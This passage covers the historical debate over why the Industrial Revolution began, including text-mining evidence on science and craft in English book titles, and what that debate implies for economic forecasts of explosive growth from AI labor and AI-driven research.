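Mokyr and McCloskey have different emphases, but both consider beliefs important. In *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, Mokyr (2020) calls her critique of institutional explanations probably the most effective one, and he accepts that rulers can hardly enforce rules that conflict with people's deepest values without a great deal of force. But he thinks the most important belief was that useful knowledge could keep improving human life.

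Belief in progress is easier to look for in print than respect for merchants is. Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026), in *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, analyzed the language of 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They report that the language of science began to separate from that of religion in the mid-eighteenth century. Works that combined scientific language with the language of political economy, the forerunner of economics, became more oriented toward progress during the Enlightenment. Works that used industrial language also became more oriented toward progress from the eighteenth century, especially if they drew on both science and political economy.

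These results fit Mokyr's theory better than McCloskey's, because the change was strongest in practical writing about science, industry and the economy. McCloskey could answer that respect for merchants would show up in sermons, plays and ordinary speech, and that a writer can respect merchants without predicting progress.

The dates are less certain. *Enlightenment ideals and belief in progress* (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study with 173,031 works, placed the separation of science and religion in the late seventeenth century and the turn toward progress in industrial writing in the seventeenth century. The timing matters because English productivity probably began to grow around 1600. Optimism in the seventeenth century could have encouraged that early growth. Optimism that began in the eighteenth century could have helped growth continue, but it could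 also have been a reaction to a century of improvement.

### Scoring novelty and borrowing in 300,000 titles

In *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, Koschnick (2026) tests Mokyr's theory directly, using about 300,000 English book titles and short patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Book titles of the period averaged about 55 words and often filled the front page, so they served as short summaries. One from 1728 advertises rules for solving quadratic and cubic equations that a reader can learn without a teacher.

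A language model converts each title into a list of 768 numbers, so titles with similar meanings get similar lists. Koschnick started with a model trained mainly on texts from before 1800 and trained it further on the titles and patents in his data. A model trained on modern English might not treat "fire engine" as meaning a steam engine, or phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning materials gave off, as an ordinary scientific idea.

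He then gives each title two scores. The novelty score compares a title with others in its field:

novelty = similarity to titles of the next 20 years / similarity to earlier titles

Each similarity is an average over the 20 closest matches. If a title's similarity is 0.66 to later titles and 0.60 to earlier ones, its novelty is 1.1, which means the field later moved in its direction. The borrowing score measures whether a title is closer to recent work in the other kind of knowledge than similar earlier titles in its own field were. A manual on pumps scores above 1 if it resembles recent physics more than earlier pump manuals did.

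For Koschnick, propositional knowledge consists of applied physics, astronomy, mathematics, chemistry and encyclopedias, or "science" for short. Prescriptive knowledge, or "craft", consists of technical works, navigation, scientific instruments and patents. Mokyr's loop then becomes two cross-elasticities:

β(science → craft) = % change in the novelty of craft titles / % change in their borrowing from science

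β(craft → science) = % change in the novelty of science titles / % change in their borrowing from craft

Both must be positive for the loop to be positive. Koschnick estimates them by comparing titles in the same field and allowing for differences between years.

| Period | Science → craft | Craft → science |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1720 | Negative | About zero |
| 1720–1739 | Changing sign | About zero |
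| 1740–1759 | 0.122 | 0.131 |
| 1760–1779 | 0.146 | 0.114 |

A craft title that borrowed twice as much from science was 10.6 percent more novel (an elasticity of 0.146). The link between borrowing and novelty changed from negative to positive around 1740 only for craft's use of science, since science's borrowing from craft had made no difference before then. Koschnick finds that some early craft titles that drew on science described projects that made no economic sense, such as a burning glass for melting metal. Others relied on traditional medicine or farming lore rather than on experiments.

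Writers in every field may have started to use similar language, which would make borrowing look productive when it was not. Koschnick checks this with placebo fields, subjects that should have contributed little to science or craft. Borrowing from poetry, drama, prophecies and similar subjects shows no upward trend. He then tests all 44 other subjects in the catalog. In 1760–1779, none affects craft as much as science does, or science as much as craft does. If the choice of subject made no difference, a result that extreme would occur about once in 45 tries. In 1740–1759, only medicine affects science more than craft does, which is unsurprising because medicine was partly a science itself.

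Koschnick also had a modern language model rewrite every title in a plainer style. This replaced more than half the words, but the positive results after 1740 remained.

### What titles and patents can reveal

Although the catalog is huge, only about 11,000 of its titles belong to science or craft, and each main estimate uses about 3,000. The scores for individual titles are also rough. Between 1720 and 1799, the correlation between a patent's novelty score and how often later sources referred to it is only 0.02. Averaging over thousands of titles can still reveal a pattern, but the scores are of little use for identifying which particular inventions mattered. A high score also doesn't mean that a work was correct. One of the 20 most novel physics titles is an attack on the natural philosophy of Sir Kenelm Digby, and it probably scores so high because Digby's ideas were influential.

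Changes in fashion are a harder problem for the novelty score than changes in style. A title scores higher if it resembles later ones, so a 1745 craft manual full of physics would score well if readers in the 1760s simply liked such books, whether or not technology improved. The placebo fields don't rule this out, since science may have been the only subject that became fashionable in this way.

Patents are closer to production than books are. Among the 784 patents that Koschnick can score between 1719 and 1779, those that borrowed more from science were no more novel until 1760. From then on, patents that borrowed twice as much were about 9 percent more novel. But patents are also an imperfect record of invention. Mokyr points out that the number of English patents was very small and showed no trend until it surged in the middle of the eighteenth century, when the patent law was already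 more than a century old. Dutch patents peaked at 119 in the 1620s and then dwindled. Inventors often relied on secrecy instead, or couldn't afford the fees. Some also cared little about profit. Claude Berthollet, the French chemist who invented chlorine bleaching, told James Watt that someone who loves science has little need of a fortune.

Reverse causation could affect all these studies. A growing economy gives people money to buy books and instruments, and it gives scientists practical problems to work on. Koschnick partly deals with this by comparing titles within a single field and year. A naval war might increase demand for both navigation manuals and astronomical tables, but it would affect all the navigation titles of that year. He still describes his results as associations. A talented author might both read more widely and write more original books, even if the reading did not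 make the books more original.

Many historians also doubt that science mattered much before the nineteenth century. Koschnick's own results give them some support. He finds no significant effect of science on patents in textiles, even though these included cotton, the most famous industry of the early Industrial Revolution. Hargreaves's spinning jenny did not draw on physics. Skilled crafts had also been improving for a long time without much theory. The real price of English watches fell by about 80 percent between 1685 and 1810, or 1.3 percent a year, as watchmakers divided up the work and learned from experience. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say wrote in 1803 that Britain owed its wealth less to scientific advances than to the practical skill of its entrepreneurs and workers.

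The steam engine is the strongest example of science contributing to industrial technology. Suction pumps could not raise water more than about ten meters, which surprised people who believed that nature would not allow a vacuum. In 1643 Evangelista Torricelli discovered that the atmosphere has weight and pressure. Otto von Guericke later built a vacuum pump, and Denis Papin used atmospheric pressure in a model steam engine. Engelsberg Ideas' *Joel Mokyr's economy of ideas* goes further, crediting public lectures on Newtonian science with leading to Watt's improved engine, though it acknowledges that orthodox historians of science reject this approach.

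Koschnick finds that science had some of its strongest effects on patents for engines, mining and metalworking, which fits this history. Science may also have helped cotton indirectly. In the early water-driven mills, a more efficient water wheel could drive more spindles, even if scientific theory played no part in the design of the spindles. His study covers only the beginning of the Industrial Revolution. It ends in 1779 because the novelty score needs 20 years of later titles.

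Craftsmen may have learned mostly a habit of measuring from science. Koschnick finds that borrowing from science brought larger gains in craft titles whose language was close to that of precise measurement. The elasticity was 0.103 for titles with an average amount of such language and 0.132 for titles one standard deviation above the average. This is compatible with the view that scientific laws contributed little to industry before 1800, because a mechanic can use an accurate gauge without knowing any theory.

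### Encyclopedia subscribers, engineers and society members

Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer (2015) measured the educated elite of French cities by the number of subscribers per head to the *Encyclopédie*, an Enlightenment reference work that described many crafts and machines in detail. Cities with more subscribers per head grew faster after France began to industrialize, but not before. Literacy among the general population did not predict growth.

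The absence of an earlier effect is evidence against reverse causation, because if subscriptions had merely marked cities that were already doing well, those cities should have been growing faster all along. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the same cities might have had other advantages that became valuable only with industry, such as banks or good connections to Paris. France also industrialized later than Britain, so its educated elites may have been better at adopting British machines than at inventing their own.

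Walker Hanlon (2025), in *The Rise of the Engineer*, used the occupations often recorded in British patents to trace how engineers became a distinct profession during the Industrial Revolution. Engineers produced more patents each than other inventors and worked on a wider range of technologies. A weaver who improved a loom usually went back to weaving, whereas an engineer could apply what he had learned to a pump and then a bridge. The profession could have grown because industry needed it, so its rise does not show what started industrialization, but it could help explain why invention didn't die down again.

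The titles Koschnick studied also list their authors' positions. Between 1740 and 1779, craft works by fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific society, borrowed about 9 percent more from science than other craft works. Membership in the Society of Arts, which promoted useful inventions, was associated with 13 percent more borrowing. Both groups also borrowed more from craft when they wrote about science. Engineers borrowed significantly more from science only when he extended the period to 1800, which is consistent with Hanlon's picture of a profession that was still forming. These comparisons can't show whether the societies taught their members to borrow or attracted people who already did.

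### The effective number of minds

All of these studies concern a small part of the population. In *Bottom-up or top-down?*, Mokyr uses the term "upper-tail human capital" for the skills and knowledge of such people, namely the best scientists, artisans, engineers, mechanics and physicians. If a few thousand of them produced most of the useful ideas, Britain's total population is a poor guide to how many such ideas to expect.

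That doesn't make numbers irrelevant. In Kremer's simple model everyone contributes and every idea reaches everyone. Dropping both assumptions gives an effective number of minds:

E = N × s × c

Here N is the population, s is the share of people with the skill and opportunity to add to useful knowledge, and c is the share of one another's work that these people can learn about and use. As an invented example, suppose an empire has 200 million people, s is one in 10,000, and c is 5 percent. Each of its 20,000 skilled people then works with the ideas of 1,000 people. On a continent of 125 million with the same s but a c of 40 percent, each works with the ideas of 5,000. The region with fewer people could therefore have more effective minds. Mokyr's European market for ideas, which crossed political borders, would have raised c.

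Skill and contact can also change much faster than population. Britain had about 48 percent more people in 1800 than in 1750. If s and c had both doubled over those years, the effective number of minds would have risen almost sixfold, and population growth would account for only about a fifth of the increase on a logarithmic scale. But neither share can exceed 100 percent, so once a society has trained and connected everyone it can, it needs more people to keep raising the effective number of minds. The population–ideas model could therefore still be right about the very long run.

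Contact matters even more if new ideas come from bringing two kinds of people together, as in Smeaton's work on waterwheels. A country with 1,000 scholars and 10,000 skilled craftsmen has 10 million possible pairs, but very few of them will meet. A learned society or journal that makes these meetings ten times as common adds as many working pairs as increasing the numbers of both scholars and craftsmen to about 3.2 times their original size.

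The evidence fits this version of the scale argument better than the simple one. Britain's population grew by only about a sixth in the first half of the eighteenth century, while the effect of science on craft went from negative to clearly positive. French city growth followed subscribers per head, which is closer to a measure of s than of N. Neither result shows that the number of skilled people is unimportant. Koschnick's method compares titles with others from the same period, so it removes the effect of anything that influenced them all equally, including the total number of authors. And people in a French city could draw on ideas from all of Europe, so the city's subscribers may have mattered mainly because they could put those ideas to use.

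On McCloskey's account, s would be much higher, because anyone who feels free to open a shop or alter a loom might contribute. Which people to include also depends on the industry. A list for steam engines might contain mostly instrument makers and readers of natural philosophy, but one for cotton would have to include an illiterate weaver.

Total population may also affect s and c. A large city such as London could support specialized instrument makers, lecturers and booksellers that a small town couldn't. But Beijing and Suzhou were large cities too, so size alone didn't produce the kind of contact Mokyr describes.

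The number of effective minds can explain invention only if researchers count those minds without using the inventions as evidence. Otherwise every inventive society will appear to have had many of them, much as Jones's estimate of property rights absorbed everything else that affected invention. Subscription lists, society memberships and recorded occupations provide independent counts for parts of Britain and France. Comparing these countries with China and India is much harder. Broadberry and Zhai's index of famous scientists covers both Britain and China, but it omits the mechanics and craftsmen who make up much of Mokyr's upper tail.

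## What the history implies for forecasts of growth from AI labor

AI systems that can do people's work might restart the feedback between population and ideas that falling birth rates broke, because companies and other owners can add AI workers as fast as they can buy chips and electricity. In a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argued that this could cause explosive growth, with world output rising by more than 30 percent a year. He tentatively put the chance of such growth this century at 30 percent, assuming that people develop sufficiently advanced AI. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about 50 percent.

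These forecasts predate the AI coding agents of 2025 and 2026, which carry out programming tasks largely on their own. Economists have since refined the theory and begun to measure how AI affects research and output.

### AI workers in place of a growing population

Erdil and Besiroglu describe an economy in which AI can do all the work:

Y = A Kᵝ

Here K includes factories, machines and the computers that run AI workers, and β measures how much output rises when K alone rises. Part of each year's output pays for more K, and part pays for research that raises productivity A. Because ideas get harder to find, what matters is the return to research, r, which is the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. Growth accelerates if

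β + r > 1

They take an r of about 0.32 from a study of the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Suppose the economy doubles its machines, its AI workers and its research effort. If β is 1, the extra K doubles output, the extra research eventually raises productivity by 25 percent, and output ends up 2.5 times as large. Output has grown by more than the inputs did, so the next doubling comes sooner. If β is 0.68, output doubles and the growth rate stays constant.

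β is much lower today because production depends on human workers. With an exponent of 0.3 on capital, doubling both capital and research effort would raise output by only 54 percent. AI raises β by turning labor into something that investment can buy. The argument for a β near 1 is that a second factory with the same machines and an identical AI staff should produce as much as the first. Shortages of land or energy could make β lower.

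A second calculation assumes no new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computer hardware able to match the human brain costs about $15,000. If that buys a worker as productive as an average American, an economy that invests 20 percent of its output could grow by more than 30 percent a year just by building more AI workers and equipment. If an AI worker cost $50,000 instead, by their formula the same growth would require investing about 46 percent of output. The $15,000 estimate assumes AI software as efficient as the brain and excludes the cost of a robot body.

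This second argument doesn't depend on any theory about population and ideas. Trammell and Korinek, in a literature review revised in 2026, also conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, but that fully automating research might not. Explosive growth may therefore depend more on whether AI can do physical work than on whether it can do science.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) develops Davidson's argument further. It models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, while higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. As with Kremer's curve, the infinity means that the model must fail before that date. The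 result also assumes that AI can already do all software research.

### The long-run curve and the returns to research

Forecasters have argued for explosive growth in two ways, and the historical debate affects the two arguments differently. David Roodman fitted a curve to world output since 10,000 BC and extended it forward. If the pattern continues, output becomes infinite this century. Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, relies mainly on models of what happens when investment can buy AI workers and researchers.

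If factories, coal or science started a new growth process around 1750, that would seriously weaken Roodman's approach, because growth rates in ancient farming societies would then be little evidence about the next century. Roodman's curve has also overpredicted growth since 1960. He and others can explain this by falling birth rates, but the forecast then relies less on the curve and more on a model of what causes growth.

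Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* accepts that distinct growth eras would undermine Roodman's extrapolation, but argues that another extrapolation would still allow a growth explosion. Robin Hanson modeled growth as a series of separate eras and calculated that world output might double every two weeks or less after a third jump similar in size to those that came with farming and industry. If an era went through 20 doublings, more than any earlier era, it would last only 40 years even with a doubling time of two years.

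Two jumps in growth are too few to predict the size or date of a third. They do show that centuries of steady growth can end, which counts against treating 2 percent a year as a permanent rate. But on their own, they give no particular reason to expect the next jump within this century, or to expect AI to cause it.

The model-based argument doesn't depend on the ancient data. Its estimate of r comes from the modern United States, and the claim that investment could buy workers is about future technology. Cold Takes therefore concludes that the theoretical case still holds if there was a phase change, though it is somewhat less solid overall. Erdil and Besiroglu also give some weight to theories that treat institutions as more fundamental, but they find the basic argument persuasive even if their model describes the past poorly.

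The separation has a drawback. Kremer's model accelerates under nearly the same condition as theirs, with people in place of AI workers. Growth accelerates when α + r is greater than 1, where α is the exponent on population. With α at 2/3 and r at 0.32, the sum is 0.99, just below the threshold. With α at 0.3, as English wages suggest, the sum is 0.62, and growth would have slowed as population rose. Kremer's calibration avoids this because it implies an r of 2.

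So either research brought much higher returns in the past, or something besides population raised growth. Either way, applying today's r to an economy full of AI researchers is risky. The return could be lower if the easiest discoveries are gone, or higher if AI finds connections between fields that people miss. A forecaster can abandon the long-run curve and keep the model, but then has much less historical evidence that the model works outside the decades used to estimate it.

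### Ten times as many minds under different institutions

Suppose institutions act as a multiplier θ, so that a society with N minds produces θN^λ ideas a year. The table shows what happens if AI makes N ten times as large.

| λ | Ideas a year | Fall in θ that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times as many | 90% |
| 0.75 (Jones's value) | 5.6 times as many | 82% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 68% |

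AI systems that do research may have an unusually low λ. Copies of one system have learned from the same material and may try the same approaches, much like masters from the same clan. Ten million copies might therefore contribute less than ten million people with different training. Their owners could reduce the overlap by giving the copies different tasks and by sharing results among them faster and more completely than human researchers do.

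A single increase in research effort would not be enough for explosive growth. With r at 0.32, multiplying research effort by ten eventually makes the economy about twice as productive, and after that the extra researchers add nothing more to the growth rate. The forecasts require the number of AI workers to keep rising as output rises.

If institutions act as a multiplier θ on the number of ideas per mind, poor institutions mostly cause delay. The condition for accelerating growth, β + r > 1, does not include θ, so a society with half as many ideas per mind still accelerates, only later. In Kremer's simple model, it takes twice as long to reach the same point. This delay is large and could decide which country leads, but it is a weak reason to doubt that growth would eventually accelerate somewhere.

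In the colonies, large populations led to worse institutions, which suggests that θ may not stay constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that rapid technological change might temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to capture institutions. If a few owners controlled most AI workers and used them to keep out competitors, θ could fall as N rose. But unlike colonial landowners, these owners would also profit directly from new techniques, at least while they faced rivals abroad.

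Political division could make growth from AI harder to block, just as it may have made growth harder to block in early modern Europe. Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation one of the more serious obstacles to explosive growth, but they think blocking such growth would generally require lasting cooperation among governments around the world. If governments decided separately, AI developers could move to the most permissive country, as exiled thinkers and craftsmen once did. Temporary or local restrictions would slow growth without stopping it.

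### Thresholds that rich economies may not have passed

By some definitions, rich economies passed the institutional threshold long ago. Their firms already pay for research, so their markets exceed the minimum size in Chu and Peretto's models. But long-run growth in those models does not depend on population size, so adding AI workers might still not raise it.

This objection weakens the estimate of r as well. Bloom and colleagues found that it took more and more research effort to keep improving individual products. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that research as a whole might still be getting no harder, if entrepreneurs replace a product with a new one once it becomes too hard to improve. Its author, who shares many of the forecasters' assumptions, has long worried that people in the effective altruism movement rely too much on models like Jones's. If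 that is right, the condition β + r > 1 is not a reliable guide to the effects of more research, although AI workers could still increase output directly.

In the guild model of Desmet and colleagues, workers in a trade can resist a new technology until outside competition takes their customers. Each new technology may have to pass this threshold again in each trade. A country can pass it for cloth and still be below it for medicine or law, where a national licensing body may protect every practitioner from AI competition. Software firms face much more competition, so AI could spread through software long before it spreads through hospitals.

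Opponents can also stop the equipment from being built. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and $85 billion worth of projects had been canceled over three years. Developers can often build elsewhere, so the cancellations reduce total computing capacity by less than the size of the canceled projects. Still, they are evidence that even the richest countries have not removed the vetoes that once protected hand production.

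### What cheap AI labor does to the incentive to invent

Robert Allen's explanation implies that high-wage countries have a strong incentive to develop AI. Ignoring electricity and upkeep, a $15,000 AI worker would pay for itself in three months if it replaced someone earning $60,000 a year, but in five years if it replaced someone earning $3,000. As with the spinning jenny, users in rich countries could pay for the improvements that later make AI workers profitable where wages are lower.

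Once AI labor is cheap, firms have less incentive to save labor. Suppose a machine costs $10,000 a year and does half of one worker's job. If the worker earns $60,000, the machine saves $30,000 in wages, so a firm buys it. If AI can do the whole job for $10,000, the machine saves only $5,000, which is less than it costs, so the firm doesn't buy it. Mark Elvin argued that cheap labor had the same effect in late imperial China.

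The analogy with China fails in one important way. China's extra workers ate the harvest that might have paid for new equipment, whereas AI workers need chips and electricity. If AI workers produce more than these cost, the surplus can pay for further investment. Total demand could therefore keep growing while the price of labor fell, and a larger market makes many inventions more valuable.

AI could also make inventing much cheaper. If AI researchers could develop the spinning jenny for a tenth of what it cost Hargreaves, it would be worth developing even for a tenth of the benefit. Allen's theory therefore gives little reason to expect invention to stop. It predicts that people would shift toward inventions that save energy, land, minerals or chips, because these would become more valuable relative to inventions that save labor.

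Energy could be the main limit on growth from AI labor, because AI workers are cheap only where electricity is cheap. Energy was also the main limit in Pomeranz's account of the Yangtze Delta. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resources investors can't quickly expand, including land and energy, might hold growth back. But they object that people who make this argument rarely calculate how far growth could go before it reached the limit.

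New technology can create work as well as replace it. Kishtainy describes how the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish displacement, in which machines take over workers' tasks, from reinstatement, in which machines create new tasks that people do better. Weaving machines ruined many handloom weavers in Manchester, some of whom worked 18 hours a day for collapsing wages. From the second half of the nineteenth century, new jobs for engineers, technicians and telephone operators helped raise wages. Developers of recent AI have mostly aimed to automate work. More new tasks for people would be good for wages and preserve the incentive to automate, but would also keep output dependent on the number of people.

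### Replacing labor as coal replaced land

Another argument for explosive growth, made in 2026, draws on the English evidence on land. Output accelerated as coal made production less dependent on land, which England could not expand. Rich countries today can't quickly expand human labor, so if AI makes production less dependent on it, growth could accelerate in the same way. This argument doesn't depend on what caused the inventions in either case.

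A simple version of the argument uses the formula

Y = A K¹⁻ˢ Lˢ

where L is the number of human workers and s is labor's share, the percentage by which output rises when L rises by 1 percent, divided by one. If L stays constant and capital eventually grows as fast as output, then

growth of output = growth of A / s

The table assumes that productivity A rises by 1 percent a year.

| Labor's share | Long-run growth of output |
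|---|---|
| 60% | 1.7% a year |
| 36% | 2.8% a year |
| 10% | 10% a year |
| 3.3% | 30% a year |

Land's importance in English production fell by roughly two-fifths between 1760 and 1860. If labor's share fell by the same proportion, it would drop from 60 to about 36 percent, and annual growth would rise from 1.7 to 2.8 percent. That would be a major economic change, but far below explosive growth. For growth to reach 30 percent without faster productivity growth, AI would have to replace labor far more completely than coal replaced land.

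Labor may also be harder to replace than land was. Coal could replace much of the land because so much of it supplied energy, but workers do thousands of different tasks. Labor's share of income had not fallen much by the mid-2020s, despite the spread of AI, and some of the work that AI can't do may grow as a share of spending when everything else gets cheaper.

Researchers can test the argument without deciding what started the Industrial Revolution or predicting what future AI will be able to do. They would need to measure how much human labor goes into producing AI, including chip design, factories, data centers and power stations. If people remained essential at any of these stages, growth could still depend on them even if AI services made up most of the economy. Nobody appears to have carefully estimated the labor share of the whole supply chain, or how fast that share is changing.

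### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose model of property rights made growth depend on the number of inventors, now emphasizes tasks that AI can't yet do. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it distinctly possible that AI will accelerate growth, although US growth has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years. But the weakest link in production limits total output. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive.

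Suppose a product takes ten hours to make, one hour for each of ten tasks. If AI does one task instantly, output per hour rises by only 11 percent. With five tasks automated it doubles, and with nine it rises tenfold. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, so AI could become extremely good at many tasks before growth changed much. In the earlier working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links have been automated.

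Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) uses US history since the mid-twentieth century to estimate how large these effects might be. Machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at the same task, so productivity at a task grew faster after it moved from people to machines. Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), reports that automation accounted for around half of past growth. Automation differs from adding more inventors, and it did not produce accelerating growth in the twentieth century.

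Their forecasts are cautious. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their estimates that AI would raise output by 4 percent by 2040 and that a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. Spread over 14 years, a 4 percent gain adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) finds that Jones has strong reasons to expect a slow start, even though he assumes that AI will keep improving very rapidly.

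Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to the remaining tasks fast enough. Their disagreement with Jones is therefore mostly about the speed of future automation, which a long historical record can't settle. Jones and Tonetti's estimates come from decades in which engineers had to automate one task at a time. A general AI system might learn many tasks at once, but the last tasks could be the hardest, because people automate the easy ones first.

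### From written code to software that people use

Software is a good place to look for weak links because AI has changed it more than almost any other industry. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same calendar week a year earlier. With all the tools together, developers recorded 180 percent more changes to their code, worked on 50 percent more projects and released 30 percent more versions of their software.

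The 180 percent increase in recorded changes and the 30 percent increase in releases are not quite comparable. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work without supervision, because those agents can't release software. Without them, recorded changes increased by about 140 percent. The pattern is still clear, since agents that worked alongside the developer raised the number of lines of code by 741 percent but releases by only 20 percent.

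Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines AI output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. As a simplified example with a single stage and equal weights, finished software would be

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is code and H is human work such as reviewing and testing. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises Y by 21 percent. Unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. The limit would disappear if AI could also do the reviewing.

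The increase in software has not yet led to more use of it either. New apps became more common on three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. The new apps may be worse, or users may need longer to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations and don't cover software that companies build for themselves, where AI might have had more effect.

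These results are consistent with a 2025 paper by Acemoglu, which Demirer and colleagues cite among those suggesting that large gains on individual tasks need not raise total output in proportion. The gains from AI may also take time to appear, as steam power was slow to raise British productivity. But a delay is not evidence that the gains will stay small. Kishtainy notes that computers raised productivity faster than steam had, and AI could be faster still.

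Joel Mokyr's account of useful knowledge suggests where research done by AI might slow down. New ideas about waterwheels were useful because John Smeaton could build models and measure their performance. Ten times as many mathematicians would have produced more predictions for him to test, most of them wrong. AI could speed up testing when a computer can check the answer, as in some mathematics and programming. A new drug or material still has to go through experiments that take time and equipment, and then someone has to persuade doctors or manufacturers to use it. Better knowledge of why a technique works might shorten both steps by ruling out poor ideas earlier and making good ones easier to accept.

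### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

AI research can also produce better AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback is strong enough for AI capabilities to accelerate without any growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. Their condition resembles the test for Mokyr's loop between science and craft, in which one improvement must lead to another at least as large:

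r × e × c > 1

The first term, r, is the return to AI research. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a system to a given level, has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort. This gives an r of about 1, much higher than the 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. The third term, c, is how much capabilities rise as efficiency improves, and is about 6.5 based on data from past AI systems. The remaining term, e, is how much research effort increases when capabilities rise by one point on an index that Epoch AI, a research organization, compiles from many tests. For the product of the three terms to exceed 1, each point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

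The estimated productivity gain is 9 percent for each point that a model's score rises. Anthropic's engineers reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, and a related model scored 16 points higher than the one available when coding agents appeared in February 2025. A 9 percent gain compounded 16 times is about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated their gains, and labor is only one input to research, so the true average is probably lower. If AI only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4 percent per point.

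An average can also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate in the paper is that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research effort still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration has not started, and even weaker evidence about whether it will start next year.

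Two of the paper's authors say much the same in a note published by METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems. They call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Other evidence in the paper suggests that the feedback is strengthening. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.

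Fast progress does not by itself show that the feedback has passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model to show that AI can improve rapidly without amplifying its own progress, for example because companies keep spending more, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Economic historians face the same difficulty with British output after 1800, because a rising growth rate could come from a self-reinforcing process, a one-time change spreading through the economy, or a steady increase in some outside input.

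Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be temporary. Suppose training an AI system has two costs of $50 million each, and AI can reduce only the first. Cutting that cost to $5 million lowers the total from $100 million to $55 million, but cutting it to zero saves only another $5 million. Experiments could be a bottleneck like the second cost. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing for experiments rather than final training runs, and more AI researchers would compete for the same computers.

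The acceleration could also stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely in the near term to improve rapidly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, than at everything the economy needs. AI research could then speed up with little change in output per person. They allow that a narrow system might discover better ways of learning and use them to become more general. Until that happened, AI would resemble one extremely productive trade in an economy where most others worked much as before.
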